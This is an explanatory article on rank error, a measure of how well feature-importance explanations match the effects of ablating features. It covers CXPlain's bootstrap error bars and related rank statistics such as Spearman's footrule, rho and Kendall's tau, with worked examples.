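# Rank error: testing feature-importance explanations against the effect of removing features

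## What is a feature-importance explanation, and how can removing features test it?

Rank error measures how accurately a feature-importance explanation describes a machine-learning model. Such an explanation gives each part of an input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a review, a score for how much it mattered to the model's output. To compute rank error, a researcher removes the parts one at a time, ranks them by how much each removal changes the output, and counts how many places each part's rank differs from its rank in the explanation. Schwab and Karlen (2019) introduced the measure in *CXPlain* while testing their own explanation method.

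People want explanations because a model can be accurate for bad reasons, which its accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. Their explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

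An explanation only helps here if it is true of the model. The usual word for this is faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behavior on a particular input. They note that an unfaithful explanation can lead a clinician to trust a diagnosis that rests on the wrong evidence, or a developer to "fix" a feature that was not causing the error. Faithfulness also matters legally in the United States, where a creditor who turns down a loan application must tell the applicant the actual principal reasons.

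### Features and scores

Schwab and Karlen trained a classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 3s, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. It reached 99.85% accuracy. This classifier is the explained model, the term for the trained model whose output somebody wants explained. Its input is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, each with a brightness between 0 (the black background) and 1 (full ink). We can take its output to be the probability p that the image shows an 8.

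A feature is a unit of input that a researcher can score and remove. Here it could be a pixel or a block of neighboring pixels. In other models it could be a word, a table column or even a unit inside the network. An importance score is the number an explanation gives a feature for one output of the model it explains. For an image of an 8, one might expect high scores on the two arcs at the left, because erasing them leaves something close to a 3.

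Methods compute their scores in different ways. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when each pixel's value changes by a tiny amount; Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman drew early heat maps of this kind in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), basing it on a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. SHAP starts with every feature unknown and reveals them one by one. A feature's score is the change in the expected output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, hides random sets of words or image patches, records the outputs, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the explained model near the input in question. The weights are the scores. Schwab and Karlen's CXPlain measures how much the explained model's error grows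 on training images without each feature, then trains a second model to estimate those amounts from the image alone. These estimates are the scores.

These methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orders. When two orders conflict, at most one can match the model's behavior under a given test, so the explanations need to be tested.

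### Why the scores have no answer key

The classifier itself is easy to check because every test image has a label, but no image comes with 784 correct importance scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, give two reasons why nobody can simply work them out. First, with one output and 784 unknowns, infinitely many lists of scores add up to the same output. Second, "importance" has no settled mathematical definition that would pick out one list.

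Sarpong and Commey show that the importance assigned to a feature can depend on the reference input used for comparison. Their example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both set to 1, so that the output is 1. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, assigns each input half the credit if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), it assigns all the credit to the second input, since only that input changes along the path. Both calculations are correct, and the model doesn't determine which reference to use, so the user has to choose.

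Without an answer key showing which features a model relied on, some tests compare the explanation with human judgment. People draw a box around the part of an image they think matters, or underline the words they think matter, and the explanation does well if its high scores fall on the marked part. In one version, the pointing game, only the highest-scoring pixel has to land in the box. This kind of agreement is called plausibility. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, measures plausibility by comparing a model's highlighted words with human annotations. It measures faithfulness separately, by removing the highlighted words and recording how the model's confidence changes.

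The two measures disagree whenever the model relies on different features than a person would. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. Some explanation methods partly redraw the input image regardless of what the model has learned, so they highlight the dog. The dog is inside the box, so the explanation passes the test even though it misses the cause of the error. The test can also reject a correct explanation. Anyone marking up those newsgroup posts would have underlined words about religion, so the explanation that picked out "Posting" and "Host" would have failed, even though it correctly identified the words the bad classifier relied on.

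Covert and Lee (2022) explain in their university lecture slides, *Evaluating XAI*, that comparing an explanation with human annotations tests the model and the explanation together, so a poor result may be due to the model. They still consider the comparison useful when the aim is to find true relationships in the data or to direct a doctor's attention to part of a scan.

Human judgment is also better evidence when people understand the whole model. Lundberg and Lee had online workers divide the credit for a "sickness score" between fever and cough. The score was 5 for one symptom alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. People can understand that rule well enough to give an informed answer, which they can't do for a neural network that reads 784 pixels.

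### Removing one feature at a time

The remaining option is to experiment on the model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy and the assumptions behind it. Rank error uses the effect of an intervention as its proxy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such effects in its definition of faithfulness, which requires the scores to predict the observed effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance.

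Ablation removes a feature's information, usually by replacing its value, and leaves the explained model unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus did this to photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering part of the scene to see which parts affected the classifier's output. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues trace the more general method to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who in 2008 estimated a feature's relevance by comparing the predictions made with the feature known and unknown. For images of digits, the simplest replacement value is 0, the background value.

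The change in output when one feature is ablated and the others are kept is that feature's ablation effect. Researchers often measure it in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{effect}_i = \text{log-odds}(p) - \text{log-odds}(p_{\setminus i})$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability for the intact image, $p_{\setminus i}$ is the probability with feature $i$ ablated, and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 0.95 probability of being an 8. The odds are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, and the log-odds are 2.94. Now set the pixels of the upper-left arc to 0 and run the classifier again. The probability falls to 0.80, the odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are 1.39. The ablation effect of that arc is the difference, about 1.56. Restore the arc, ablate the next block, and so on. With invented figures for four blocks, the results might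 look like this (the effects come from unrounded log-odds):

| Ablated block | Probability of 8 | Log-odds | Ablation effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 2.94 | | |
| Upper-left arc | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Lower-left arc | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Central crossing | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 2 |
| Right-hand arc | 0.97 | 3.48 | −0.53 | 3 |

Zintgraf and colleagues explain that a positive effect means the feature was evidence for the class, so the model becomes less confident without it, while a negative effect means the feature was evidence against the class. In the table, removing the right-hand arc, which a 3 also has, makes the classifier slightly more confident that the digit is an 8.

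Effects are measured in log-odds rather than probability because a confident model can lose a lot of evidence while its probability hardly changes. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is only 0.04 in probability, but it is 1.65 in log-odds, which is more than the fall from 0.95 to 0.80. This matters when comparing or averaging effects across images. Within a single image, the choice of scale doesn't change the order of the effects, because they all start from the same p and log-odds always rise with probability. But it can change the order if a researcher ignores signs and ranks features by the absolute size of their effects. Starting from 0.95, a fall to 0.92 is a bigger change in probability than a rise to 0.97 (0.03 against 0.02), but a smaller change in log-odds (0.50 against 0.53).

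The table uses blocks of pixels because a single pixel seldom matters much in a large image. Schwab and Karlen recommend grouping adjacent pixels for that reason. Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing one pixel from a photograph had a measurable effect, although they had expected none. They had difficulty interpreting the signs with windows that small, however, and preferred patches.

Ablation can measure the effect of every feature, but people still use other explanation methods, largely because ablation takes so much computation. Ablating every pixel of a digit image takes 785 runs of the classifier, one for the intact image and one per pixel, while a gradient method needs a single backward pass. Zintgraf and colleagues' version of ablation, which tries several replacement values for each patch, took between 20 and 70 minutes per photograph, depending on the network. It makes sense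 to run ablation on a sample of images to test whether a faster method can be trusted.

Researchers used images of 8s and 3s for such tests before CXPlain. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), choosing those whose scores most favored the original digit over a target digit, and measured how far the log-odds moved toward the target. Lundberg and Lee repeated the 8-to-3 version with their own method. Such a test gives one number for a whole group of pixels, so researchers cannot tell from it which pixel had the wrong score. Removing each feature separately gives a measured effect to compare with each feature's score. Rank error uses these separate effects as its reference, though this choice is contestable because features can work together.

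### Why compare orders and not numbers

We generally can't subtract a feature's score from its ablation effect, because the score's units depend on the explanation method. A gradient is the change in output per unit of brightness. SHAP's scores are amounts of output that add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. LIME's scores are weights in a fitted sum, with all but a chosen number set to zero. CXPlain's scores are shares that add up to 1.

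For some of their comparisons, Schwab and Karlen put the methods on one scale by dividing the absolute value of each score by the sum of the absolute values. This makes the sizes of the scores comparable but removes their signs. Suppose SHAP gives the four blocks in the table scores of 1.1, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.2. After rescaling, the central crossing and the right-hand arc have the same score, although one counted for the 8 and the other against it.

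Comparing orders avoids the conversion. The same SHAP scores, unconverted, put the blocks in the same order as the ablation effects do. Suppose CXPlain gives the blocks shares of 0.55, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.05. These shares can be ranked without converting them to log-odds. In the resulting order, the first and last blocks are in the right places and the middle two are swapped, so each of those two is one place out.

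Users also rely heavily on the order of features in an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no one can be expected to follow a prediction with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight, so LIME shows a short list. The creditor's notice is also a list of principal reasons. In both cases, ranking the features in the wrong order can leave the real reason off the list. Users don't always rely on order alone, since LIME's bar charts also show the weights and a careful reader can use them.

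Ranks keep only the order of the scores. Covert and Lee note that a ranking stays the same under any change that preserves order, so an explanation whose scores are all a hundred times too large can still be rated perfect. So can one that makes the upper-left arc overwhelmingly important and the lower-left arc barely important, when the true ratio of their effects is about two to one. Ranks also don't show which scores are above or below zero, so they can't distinguish weak evidence for an 8 from evidence against it. A rank comparison penalizes swapping two features next to each other in the ranking equally, whether their effects are nearly identical or far apart. A user who needs to know how much more one reason counted than another needs a test of the scores themselves. Infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues examine, is such a test. It subtracts the actual change in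 output from the change that the scores predict for each alteration of the input, then averages the squared differences.

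## How is rank error defined, and what was it first used to show?

Schwab and Karlen defined rank error to test the error bars that CXPlain puts on its importance scores. They compared CXPlain with SHAP, LIME and other methods using a different measure, so their paper doesn't show which method has the lowest rank error.

### A second model that predicts the effects

CXPlain, short for causal explanation, learns from images with known labels. Schwab and Karlen write the growth in the explained model's error when one feature is ablated as

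$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_{\setminus i} - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on the intact image and $\varepsilon_{\setminus i}$ is the error with feature $i$ ablated. Dividing each difference by the total turns the differences into shares:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j \Delta\varepsilon_j}$$

For a classifier, the usual error is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. For the image of an 8 in the previous section's table, p is 0.95 when the image is intact and 0.80 without the upper-left arc. Removing the arc therefore raises the error from 0.051 to 0.223, a difference of 0.172. The differences for the other three blocks are 0.054, 0.011 and −0.021. These differences put the blocks in the same order as the ablation effects in log-odds, though the values differ, because both quantities grow as the probability of an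 8 falls.

Removing the right-hand arc makes the error smaller, so its share is −0.10. Schwab and Karlen state that the shares lie between 0 and 1, but they give no rule for negative shares. If we count this one as zero, the four shares are 0.73, 0.23, 0.04 and 0.

The second model learns to predict these shares by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares lies from another, averaged over the training images:

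$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i \omega_i \log\frac{\omega_i}{\hat{a}_i}$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the second model's estimate for feature $i$. The divergence is zero when the estimates match the true shares, and it becomes large when a feature with a big share gets a tiny estimate. So the training depends on the sizes of the scores, while rank error depends only on their order.

The word "causal" comes from the economist Clive Granger, who counted one variable as a cause of another if leaving it out made predictions of the other worse. Schwab and Karlen warn that their scores are causal only in this sense. A high score means that the feature improved the explained model's predictions, not that it causes anything outside the model. A referee for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that because the scores are based on error, a feature that moves a model from one wrong class to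 another can get no score if the error stays the same. That can't happen when the only classes are 8 and 3, but it could matter to someone debugging a classifier with a thousand classes.

### Is the second model necessary?

Another of Schwab and Karlen's referees asked why anyone should train a second model when the measured shares already give each feature's importance. Schwab and Karlen agree in the paper that the measured shares are enough when labels are available, for instance while a developer is building the model. The second model is for new images that arrive without labels, so nobody can compute the error.

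CXPlain was also faster than SHAP and LIME in Schwab and Karlen's tests. It explained 100 MNIST images in about half a minute, while each of the other two took between six and nine minutes. For 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, CXPlain took 34 seconds and the others took more than two hours each. These times exclude preparation. Computing the true shares for N training images with p features takes N(p + 1) runs of the explained model. That is about 2.4 million runs for the 11,982 training images of 8s and 3s, each cut into 196 blocks, and the second model then needs several minutes of training.

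Ablation needed less computation here than the comparison with SHAP and LIME suggests. Schwab and Karlen gave each of those methods 10,000 altered copies of every image, while ablating 196 blocks one at a time takes 197 runs, about a fiftieth as many. The change in log-odds, unlike the error, can also be computed without a label. For images divided this coarsely, a user could measure the ablation effects directly.

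### How the paper compared explanation methods

For the comparison, Schwab and Karlen used the kind of test that Shrikumar and colleagues had used on digits, in which an explanation is considered better if masking its highest-scoring features causes a bigger fall in log-odds. They masked the top 10% of each of 100 MNIST test images and the top 30% of each of 100 ImageNet test photographs. The ImageNet classifier distinguished gorillas from zebras with 96.73% accuracy.

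On MNIST, the second model was either a plain network with two hidden layers or a U-net, a design developed for dividing images into labeled regions. The U-net did significantly better than the plain network (p < 0.001) and about as well as DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. On ImageNet, the U-net beat LIME, the best of the competing methods (p < 0.01). The two gradient methods did relatively poorly on both datasets.

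One of Schwab and Karlen's referees suspected that this measure favored CXPlain, whose training target is also an effect of masking. These results are for groups of features masked together and include no rank error for any of the methods.

### Error bars from an ensemble

A single CXPlain model gives each feature one number, with no indication of how far to trust it. Schwab and Karlen get an error bar by training many such models on slightly different data, a technique called the bootstrap. They draw N images at random from the N training images, putting each one back after drawing it, so some images appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They train a CXPlain model on this resample and repeat the process until they have M models.

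Each of the M models then scores the new image. A feature's importance score is the median of its M scores, and its estimated uncertainty, $u_i$, is the width of the interval between their 5th and 95th percentiles. For example, if five models give a block the scores 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.34, its importance score is 0.25 and the interval is about 0.12 wide, using linear interpolation to find the percentiles.

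The interval's width measures how much the scores depend on which images were in the training set. It can't reveal an error that all M models share. If they all score the lower-left arc too low by the same amount, the interval is narrow but the score is wrong. Schwab and Karlen introduced rank error to test whether narrow intervals go with accurate scores.

### The definition and the experiment

For each feature $i$, Schwab and Karlen define

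$$\mathrm{RE}_i = \left|\,\mathrm{rank}_{\Delta\text{log-odds}}(i) - \mathrm{rank}_{\hat{f}_{\text{exp}}}(i)\,\right|$$

The first rank is the feature's place in the ablation ranking, which orders features by change in log-odds. The second is its place by the scores of the explanation model, $\hat{f}_{\text{exp}}$. Both run from 0 to p − 1. The rank error is 0 when the two ranks match, and it reaches its maximum of p − 1 when a feature comes first in one ranking and last in the other. The absolute value discards direction, so a feature ranked ten places too high has the same rank error as one ranked ten places too low.

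The definition gives one number per feature, and the experiment needed exactly that, because each feature also has its own interval. Here are invented figures for the five blocks with the largest ablation effects in an image of 196 blocks:

| Rank by ablation effect | Rank in the explanation | Rank error | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 0.025 |
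| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 30 | 26 | 0.045 |

If the intervals are informative, features with wider intervals should have larger rank errors. Schwab and Karlen measured this relationship with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation between the last two columns of the table is 0.89.

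They did this for 100 MNIST images that the CXPlain models had not seen in training. They used only the top 2.5% of pixels by ablation effect, and only pixels with an effect above 0. The result was a collection of correlations, which they passed through the Fisher z-transform:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Correlations can't exceed 1, so high ones bunch together just below it. The transform spreads them out, turning 0.50 into 0.55, 0.80 into 1.10 and 0.95 into 1.83. As a baseline, Schwab and Karlen gave the pixels random uncertainty estimates instead of interval widths.

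Five models were enough to beat the random baseline, and a hundred did better than five (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The paper also shows maps for three digits, in which the regions with large rank errors look much like those with wide intervals.

Those p-values establish that the correlations are higher than chance would give, but not how high. Schwab and Karlen report the sizes only in a figure. The only other clue is the log of a run with five models, which the official PDF contains as hidden text behind some of its figures. The log lists 100 unlabeled numbers with a mean of 1.14 and a standard deviation of 0.55. Many of them are above 1, so they can't be plain correlations, and they fit the scale of the figure. If they are z-transformed correlations, the mean corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82, and 90 of the 100 images have a correlation above 0.5. These estimates are a rough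 guide at best, because the run used a smaller network than the paper describes (75 units in each hidden layer instead of 126).

### What the paper leaves unstated

It isn't clear how many features went into each correlation. Schwab and Karlen refer to the top 2.5% of pixels, but their MNIST explanations score 2 by 2 blocks of pixels in a 14 by 14 map. The top 2.5% would be about 5 features per image if the features were the 196 blocks, or about 20 if they were the 784 pixels. The log in their PDF suggests they were pixels, since the network it describes computes 196 scores and then expands them to 784. In that case the four pixels in each block share one score, so 20 pixels might have as few as five different scores.

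A correlation across five points from one image is weak evidence, because two lists of five unrelated numbers have a correlation above 0.5 about one time in five. The result is convincing because it rests on 100 images. If the reading of the log is right, 90 of them had a correlation above 0.5, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

Schwab and Karlen also don't say what they replaced masked blocks with. They describe zero and the average value as valid choices for most data, but zero only when it has no special meaning. In a separate demonstration on Twitter messages, they masked a word by deleting it. In their released code, they present zero as a sensible default for images, so they most likely used zero. In MNIST, though, zero is the black background, so masking a block with no ink would not change it.

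Anyone reproducing the experiment would have to settle both matters first, since they affect which features count as the top 2.5% and in what order.

### Why use ranks at all?

A referee asked Schwab and Karlen why the rank-based method was necessary when they could have computed the true importances for the test images and checked whether the intervals fitted them.

A direct check would compute the true share $\omega_i$ of each block in a test image and count how often it falls inside the block's interval. A 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time, which is what statisticians normally mean by calibration. Schwab and Karlen also use the phrase "well calibrated", but they look for a high correlation between interval width and rank error, which is a weaker property. Dividing every interval width by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, but the intervals would miss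 far more of the true values.

They say they used ranks because true importances for individual features are usually unavailable. That is generally true, but in this experiment they take the measured change in log-odds as the truth. Units were not an obstacle either, because the experiment tested only CXPlain, whose scores are shares. The test images have labels, so the formula used to compute the training targets would have given true shares for them as well.

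The paper doesn't make the better argument for ranks. A block with a share of 0.30 has room for a much bigger error than a block with a share of 0.003, and its interval will usually be wider. Width and error in shares would then rise together merely because both grow with the score, so a strong correlation between them wouldn't mean much. Ranks remove some of this effect. The referee's proposal to count how often the intervals contain the true share would avoid that correlation altogether, so it still looks like the better test of the intervals.

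The conference published Schwab and Karlen's reply to the referees alongside the paper, and according to the meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), the referees found the reply compelling. One referee cites a statement in it that CXPlain isn't meant to estimate what would happen if a feature's value changed. That statement concerns the method's purpose and doesn't answer the question about ranks. The final paper keeps the rank test and reports no check of how often the intervals contain the true shares.

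### Could the score alone do as well?

Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline would use information the user already has without training an ensemble, most obviously the importance score itself.

In this experiment, the score would probably have predicted rank error very well. The test includes only features near the top of the ablation ranking. With five blocks per image, the true ranks are 0 to 4, so a block's rank error can differ from its rank in the explanation by at most 4. In the table above, the explanation's ranks are 2, 0, 9, 1 and 30, and the rank errors are 2, 1, 7, 2 and 26. The correlation between those two lists is above 0.99, compared with 0.89 for the interval widths. On these invented figures, treating lower-scored blocks as more doubtful would therefore work better than using the ensemble. The advantage would shrink if the explanation made only small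 errors, or if the test covered 20 pixels with true ranks from 0 to 19.

The same rule would be a poor guide in practice, because a user doesn't know which features have the largest ablation effects, and most low scores are correct. The rule works in the experiment because Schwab and Karlen selected the features with the largest true effects, so any low score among them had to be a mistake. That selection also makes it hard to tell how useful the interval widths would be to someone looking at a whole explanation.

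Schwab and Karlen found positive correlations between interval width and rank error, which suggests that the widths reflect more than the size of the scores. Shares near zero have little room to vary, so one might expect the highest scores to have the widest intervals. Among the selected features, the highest scores also tend to have the smallest rank errors, so widths that merely followed the scores would have correlated negatively with rank error. Apparently the ensemble members disagreed most about features that they ranked too low, which is what an error bar ought to indicate.

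Even then, a wide interval doesn't always put a feature's importance in doubt. *REPEAT* (2024), a paper on uncertainty in explanations of image representations, gives the example of a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2, where anything above 2 counts as important. The whole interval lies above 2, so the pixel is important despite the uncertainty in its score. A score of 2.1 ± 0.3 has a much narrower interval, but that interval includes values below 2, so the pixel may not be important. Users therefore have to consider the width together with the score. A test of the widths should also account for the score, and check whether wider intervals go with larger rank errors among features that have similar scores. Schwab and Karlen used only the random baseline, so their experiment doesn't show whether this is the case.

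## How large is a given rank error, and how does it relate to other rank measures?

One block in the previous section's table of invented figures had a rank error of 26. An error that large is possible with 196 features but not with 20, where the maximum is 19. How bad it is depends partly on the block's true rank. Statisticians have studied differences in rank for more than a century, and their results give a scale for judging them.

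### The footrule, rho and tau

Adding up the rank errors of all p features gives

$$D = \sum_i \mathrm{RE}_i$$

Statisticians call this sum Spearman's footrule, after the psychologist Charles Spearman. Úbeda-Flores (2005), in *Multivariate Versions of Blomqvist's Beta and Spearman's Footrule*, traces it to a 1906 paper by Spearman. Dividing the sum by p gives the mean rank error.

The footrule is always an even number. Both rankings use each number from 0 to p − 1 exactly once, so the signed differences add up to zero. Making a negative difference positive adds an even number to the total (turning −3 into 3 adds 6), so the total stays even. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2021), in *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"*, report that Noga Alon found this argument when he was twelve, as his parents' guests used the same formula to score their guesses of the final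 order of the Eurovision Song Contest. An odd total therefore indicates an arithmetic mistake or tied ranks.

Spearman's rho uses the squares of the same differences. It is Pearson's correlation applied to the two lists of ranks, and it reduces to a short formula because both lists contain the same numbers. Each list has the same sum of squared deviations from its mean, $S = p(p^2-1)/12$. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two ranks measured from their mean, then

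$$\sum_i d_i^2 = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2 = 2S - 2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

The correlation is $\sum_i a_i b_i / S$. Solving for it gives the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Spearman rho metric*:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau ignores distances and looks at pairs of features. Five features form ten pairs, and p features form p(p − 1)/2. If the explanation puts I of those pairs in the wrong order, then

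$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4I}{p(p-1)}$$

Rho and tau are both 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Some papers rescale tau. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012), for example, uses a version that runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree. A value of 0.6 on that scale is 0.2 on the usual one. All these formulas assume that no features tie, but there are corrected versions for data with ties.

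### Five features, several wrong orders

Suppose the ablation ranking of five features is A, B, C, D, E. The table gives the three measures for some orders an explanation might produce.

| Order in the explanation | Rank errors of A, B, C, D, E | Mean rank error | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C E D | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C B A D E | 2, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B C D E A | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
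| D E C A B | 3, 3, 0, 3, 3 | 2.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| E D C B A | 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 | 2.4 | −1 | −1 |

The order B A C E D has two pairs of neighbors swapped. The rank errors sum to 4, as do their squares, so rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are in the wrong order, which makes tau 0.6.

In B C D E A, the most important feature drops to last place and the others each move up one. The footrule and the number of wrong pairs both double, to 8 and 4 respectively. The sum of squares rises from 4 to 20, because A alone contributes 16. This lowers rho to 0, although the explanation still has B, C, D and E in the right order among themselves.

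Mean rank error counts every place equally, so one feature four places out adds as much error as four features one place out. Rho gives much more weight to one large displacement than to several small ones with the same total. With tau, a displaced feature adds one wrongly ordered pair for each feature it has wrongly passed. Someone who mainly fears that an explanation will rank an important feature far too low has a reason to prefer rho, though an unimportant feature ranked too high by the same number of places lowers rho just as much.

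One reasonable measure even puts B C D E A closer to the right order than B A C E D. *Metrics on Groups, and Their Statistical Uses* (Diaconis, 1988) describes Ulam's distance, the number of items you have to take out and reinsert to restore the right order, as with books on a shelf. B C D E A needs one move, putting A back at the front, while B A C E D needs two.

### The Diaconis–Graham bounds

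In 1977 Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that the footrule and the number of wrongly ordered pairs can't drift far apart. Let I be the number of wrong pairs, which mathematicians call inversions. Let T be the smallest number of exchanges that restores the true order, where an exchange may swap any two features, however far apart. Then

$$I + T \le D \le 2I$$

The upper bound has a short proof. Swapping neighboring features I times can turn the true order into the explanation's order. Each swap moves two features by one place, so it adds at most 2 to the footrule. The lower bound is much harder to prove. Diaconis and Graham also asked which orders reach it exactly. Cornwell and McNew date the first answer to 2013 in *Links and the Diaconis-Graham Inequality* (2024).

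For B A C E D, I and T are both 2, so both bounds, and therefore the footrule, equal 4. For B C D E A, I and T are both 4, so the footrule is 8. C B A D E has three wrong pairs but needs only one exchange, so the bounds allow anything from 4 to 6, and the actual footrule is 4. According to *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities* (Hadjicostas and Monico, 2015), the footrule is less than 2I exactly when the explanation reverses the order of some three features, as it does here with A, B and C. B is on the wrong side of both A and C, but the two mistakes cancel, so B keeps its own rank and has a rank error of 0.

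The bounds are useful when a paper reports tau and a reader wants to know roughly how many places a typical feature is out. Rearranging the definition of tau gives I = (1 − τ)p(p − 1)/4. Dropping T, which adds less than one place per feature, we get

$$\frac{(1-\tau)(p-1)}{4} \le \text{mean rank error} \le \frac{(1-\tau)(p-1)}{2}$$

With 196 features and a tau of 0.5, the mean rank error must lie between about 24 and 49 places. The two measures are usually more closely related than these bounds require. Ekhad and Zeilberger calculated that, over random orders, the correlation between the footrule and the number of inversions approaches 3/√10, or about 0.95, as the number of features grows.

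### What a random order would score

An explanation that put the features in random order would still have a limited mean rank error, and that level is the natural thing to compare with. In a random order, each feature is equally likely to land on any of the p ranks. Averaged over all features, the expected error is therefore the expected distance between two ranks drawn independently from 0 to p − 1. Of the p² possible draws, 2(p − k) have a distance of k, so

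$$\text{chance level} = \frac{1}{p^2}\sum_{k=1}^{p-1} 2k(p-k) = \frac{p^2-1}{3p}$$

A random order has an average mean rank error of 1.6 for five features and 65.3 for 196. The order B C D E A, with a mean rank error of 1.6, is therefore no better than random, but the same error across 196 features would be close to perfect. A raw rank error means little without the number of features.

Dividing by the chance level removes most of the difficulty:

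$$f = 1 - \frac{\text{mean rank error}}{(p^2-1)/(3p)} = 1 - \frac{3D}{p^2-1}$$

This is the normalized footrule, which appears in the same form in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 on average for a random one. The order B A C E D scores 0.5.

At the negative end of the scale, a complete reversal scores about −0.5 rather than −1, and other orders can score the same. Hadjicostas and Monico give the largest possible footrule as p²/2, rounded down. With an even number of features, an explanation reaches this maximum whenever it ranks the whole bottom half of the true order above the whole top half, in any order within each half. In the last two rows of the table, which cover five features, D E C A B and the full reversal have the same mean rank error but different values of rho and tau. This could matter for a method that reverses the signs of its scores, since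 the resulting order has the same footrule as some other very bad orders. In *The W-footrule coefficient*, de Amo, García-Fernandez and Úbeda-Flores (2026) propose a companion measure of the distance from a full reversal, which is −1 for a reversed order but only 0.5 for a perfect one.

Some people may prefer to divide the footrule by its maximum, so that 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. A random order then scores about two thirds, which is easy to mistake for partial success.

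The mean rank error of random orders also varies, and it varies more relative to its average when there are few features. Diaconis gives the variance of the footrule as (p + 1)(2p² + 7)/45. For 196 features, the standard deviation of the mean rank error is therefore about 3 places. A mean of 58 would be about two and a half standard deviations below chance, so it would be unlikely to arise by luck, even though its normalized score would be only 0.11. With five features, even a good result could plausibly be luck. Of the 120 possible orders, 17 have a mean rank error of 0.8 or less, so a random explanation does at least as well as B A C E D about 14% of the time.

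An explanation with chance-level rank error isn't necessarily random. Diaconis points out that two quantities can depend on each other and still have the same average difference in rank as unrelated ones. For example, the ranking B C D E A has chance-level error even though four of its five features are in the right relative order.

One way to interpret values between chance and perfection is to model an explanation's scores as the true effects plus random noise. Zuk and colleagues worked out the expected tau when both the true values and the noise follow a normal distribution. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the true values, the two rankings agree on 75% of pairs, which is a tau of 0.5. A formula from de Amo and colleagues gives the matching normalized footrule, about 0.48. With 196 features, that is a mean rank error of roughly 34 places. Halving the noise reduces it to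 about 20. So scores can follow the true effects fairly well and still have a mean rank error of 20 places. Real ablation effects may not follow a normal distribution, though, and if many of them are close to zero, even slight noise will reshuffle those features.

### The same error at different true ranks

The figure of 65.3 is an average over all true ranks, and it is the wrong comparison for any particular feature. A feature with true rank i has i places above it and p − 1 − i places below it. A random explanation puts it on each rank with probability 1/p, so its expected rank error is

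$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{i} k + \sum_{k=1}^{p-1-i} k\right) = \frac{i(i+1) + (p-1-i)(p-i)}{2p}$$

If 196 features are ranked at random, the expected rank error is 97.5 for the top or bottom feature and 49 for a feature in the middle. The middle value is lower because a feature there can be at most 98 places out, while the top or bottom feature can be 195 places out.

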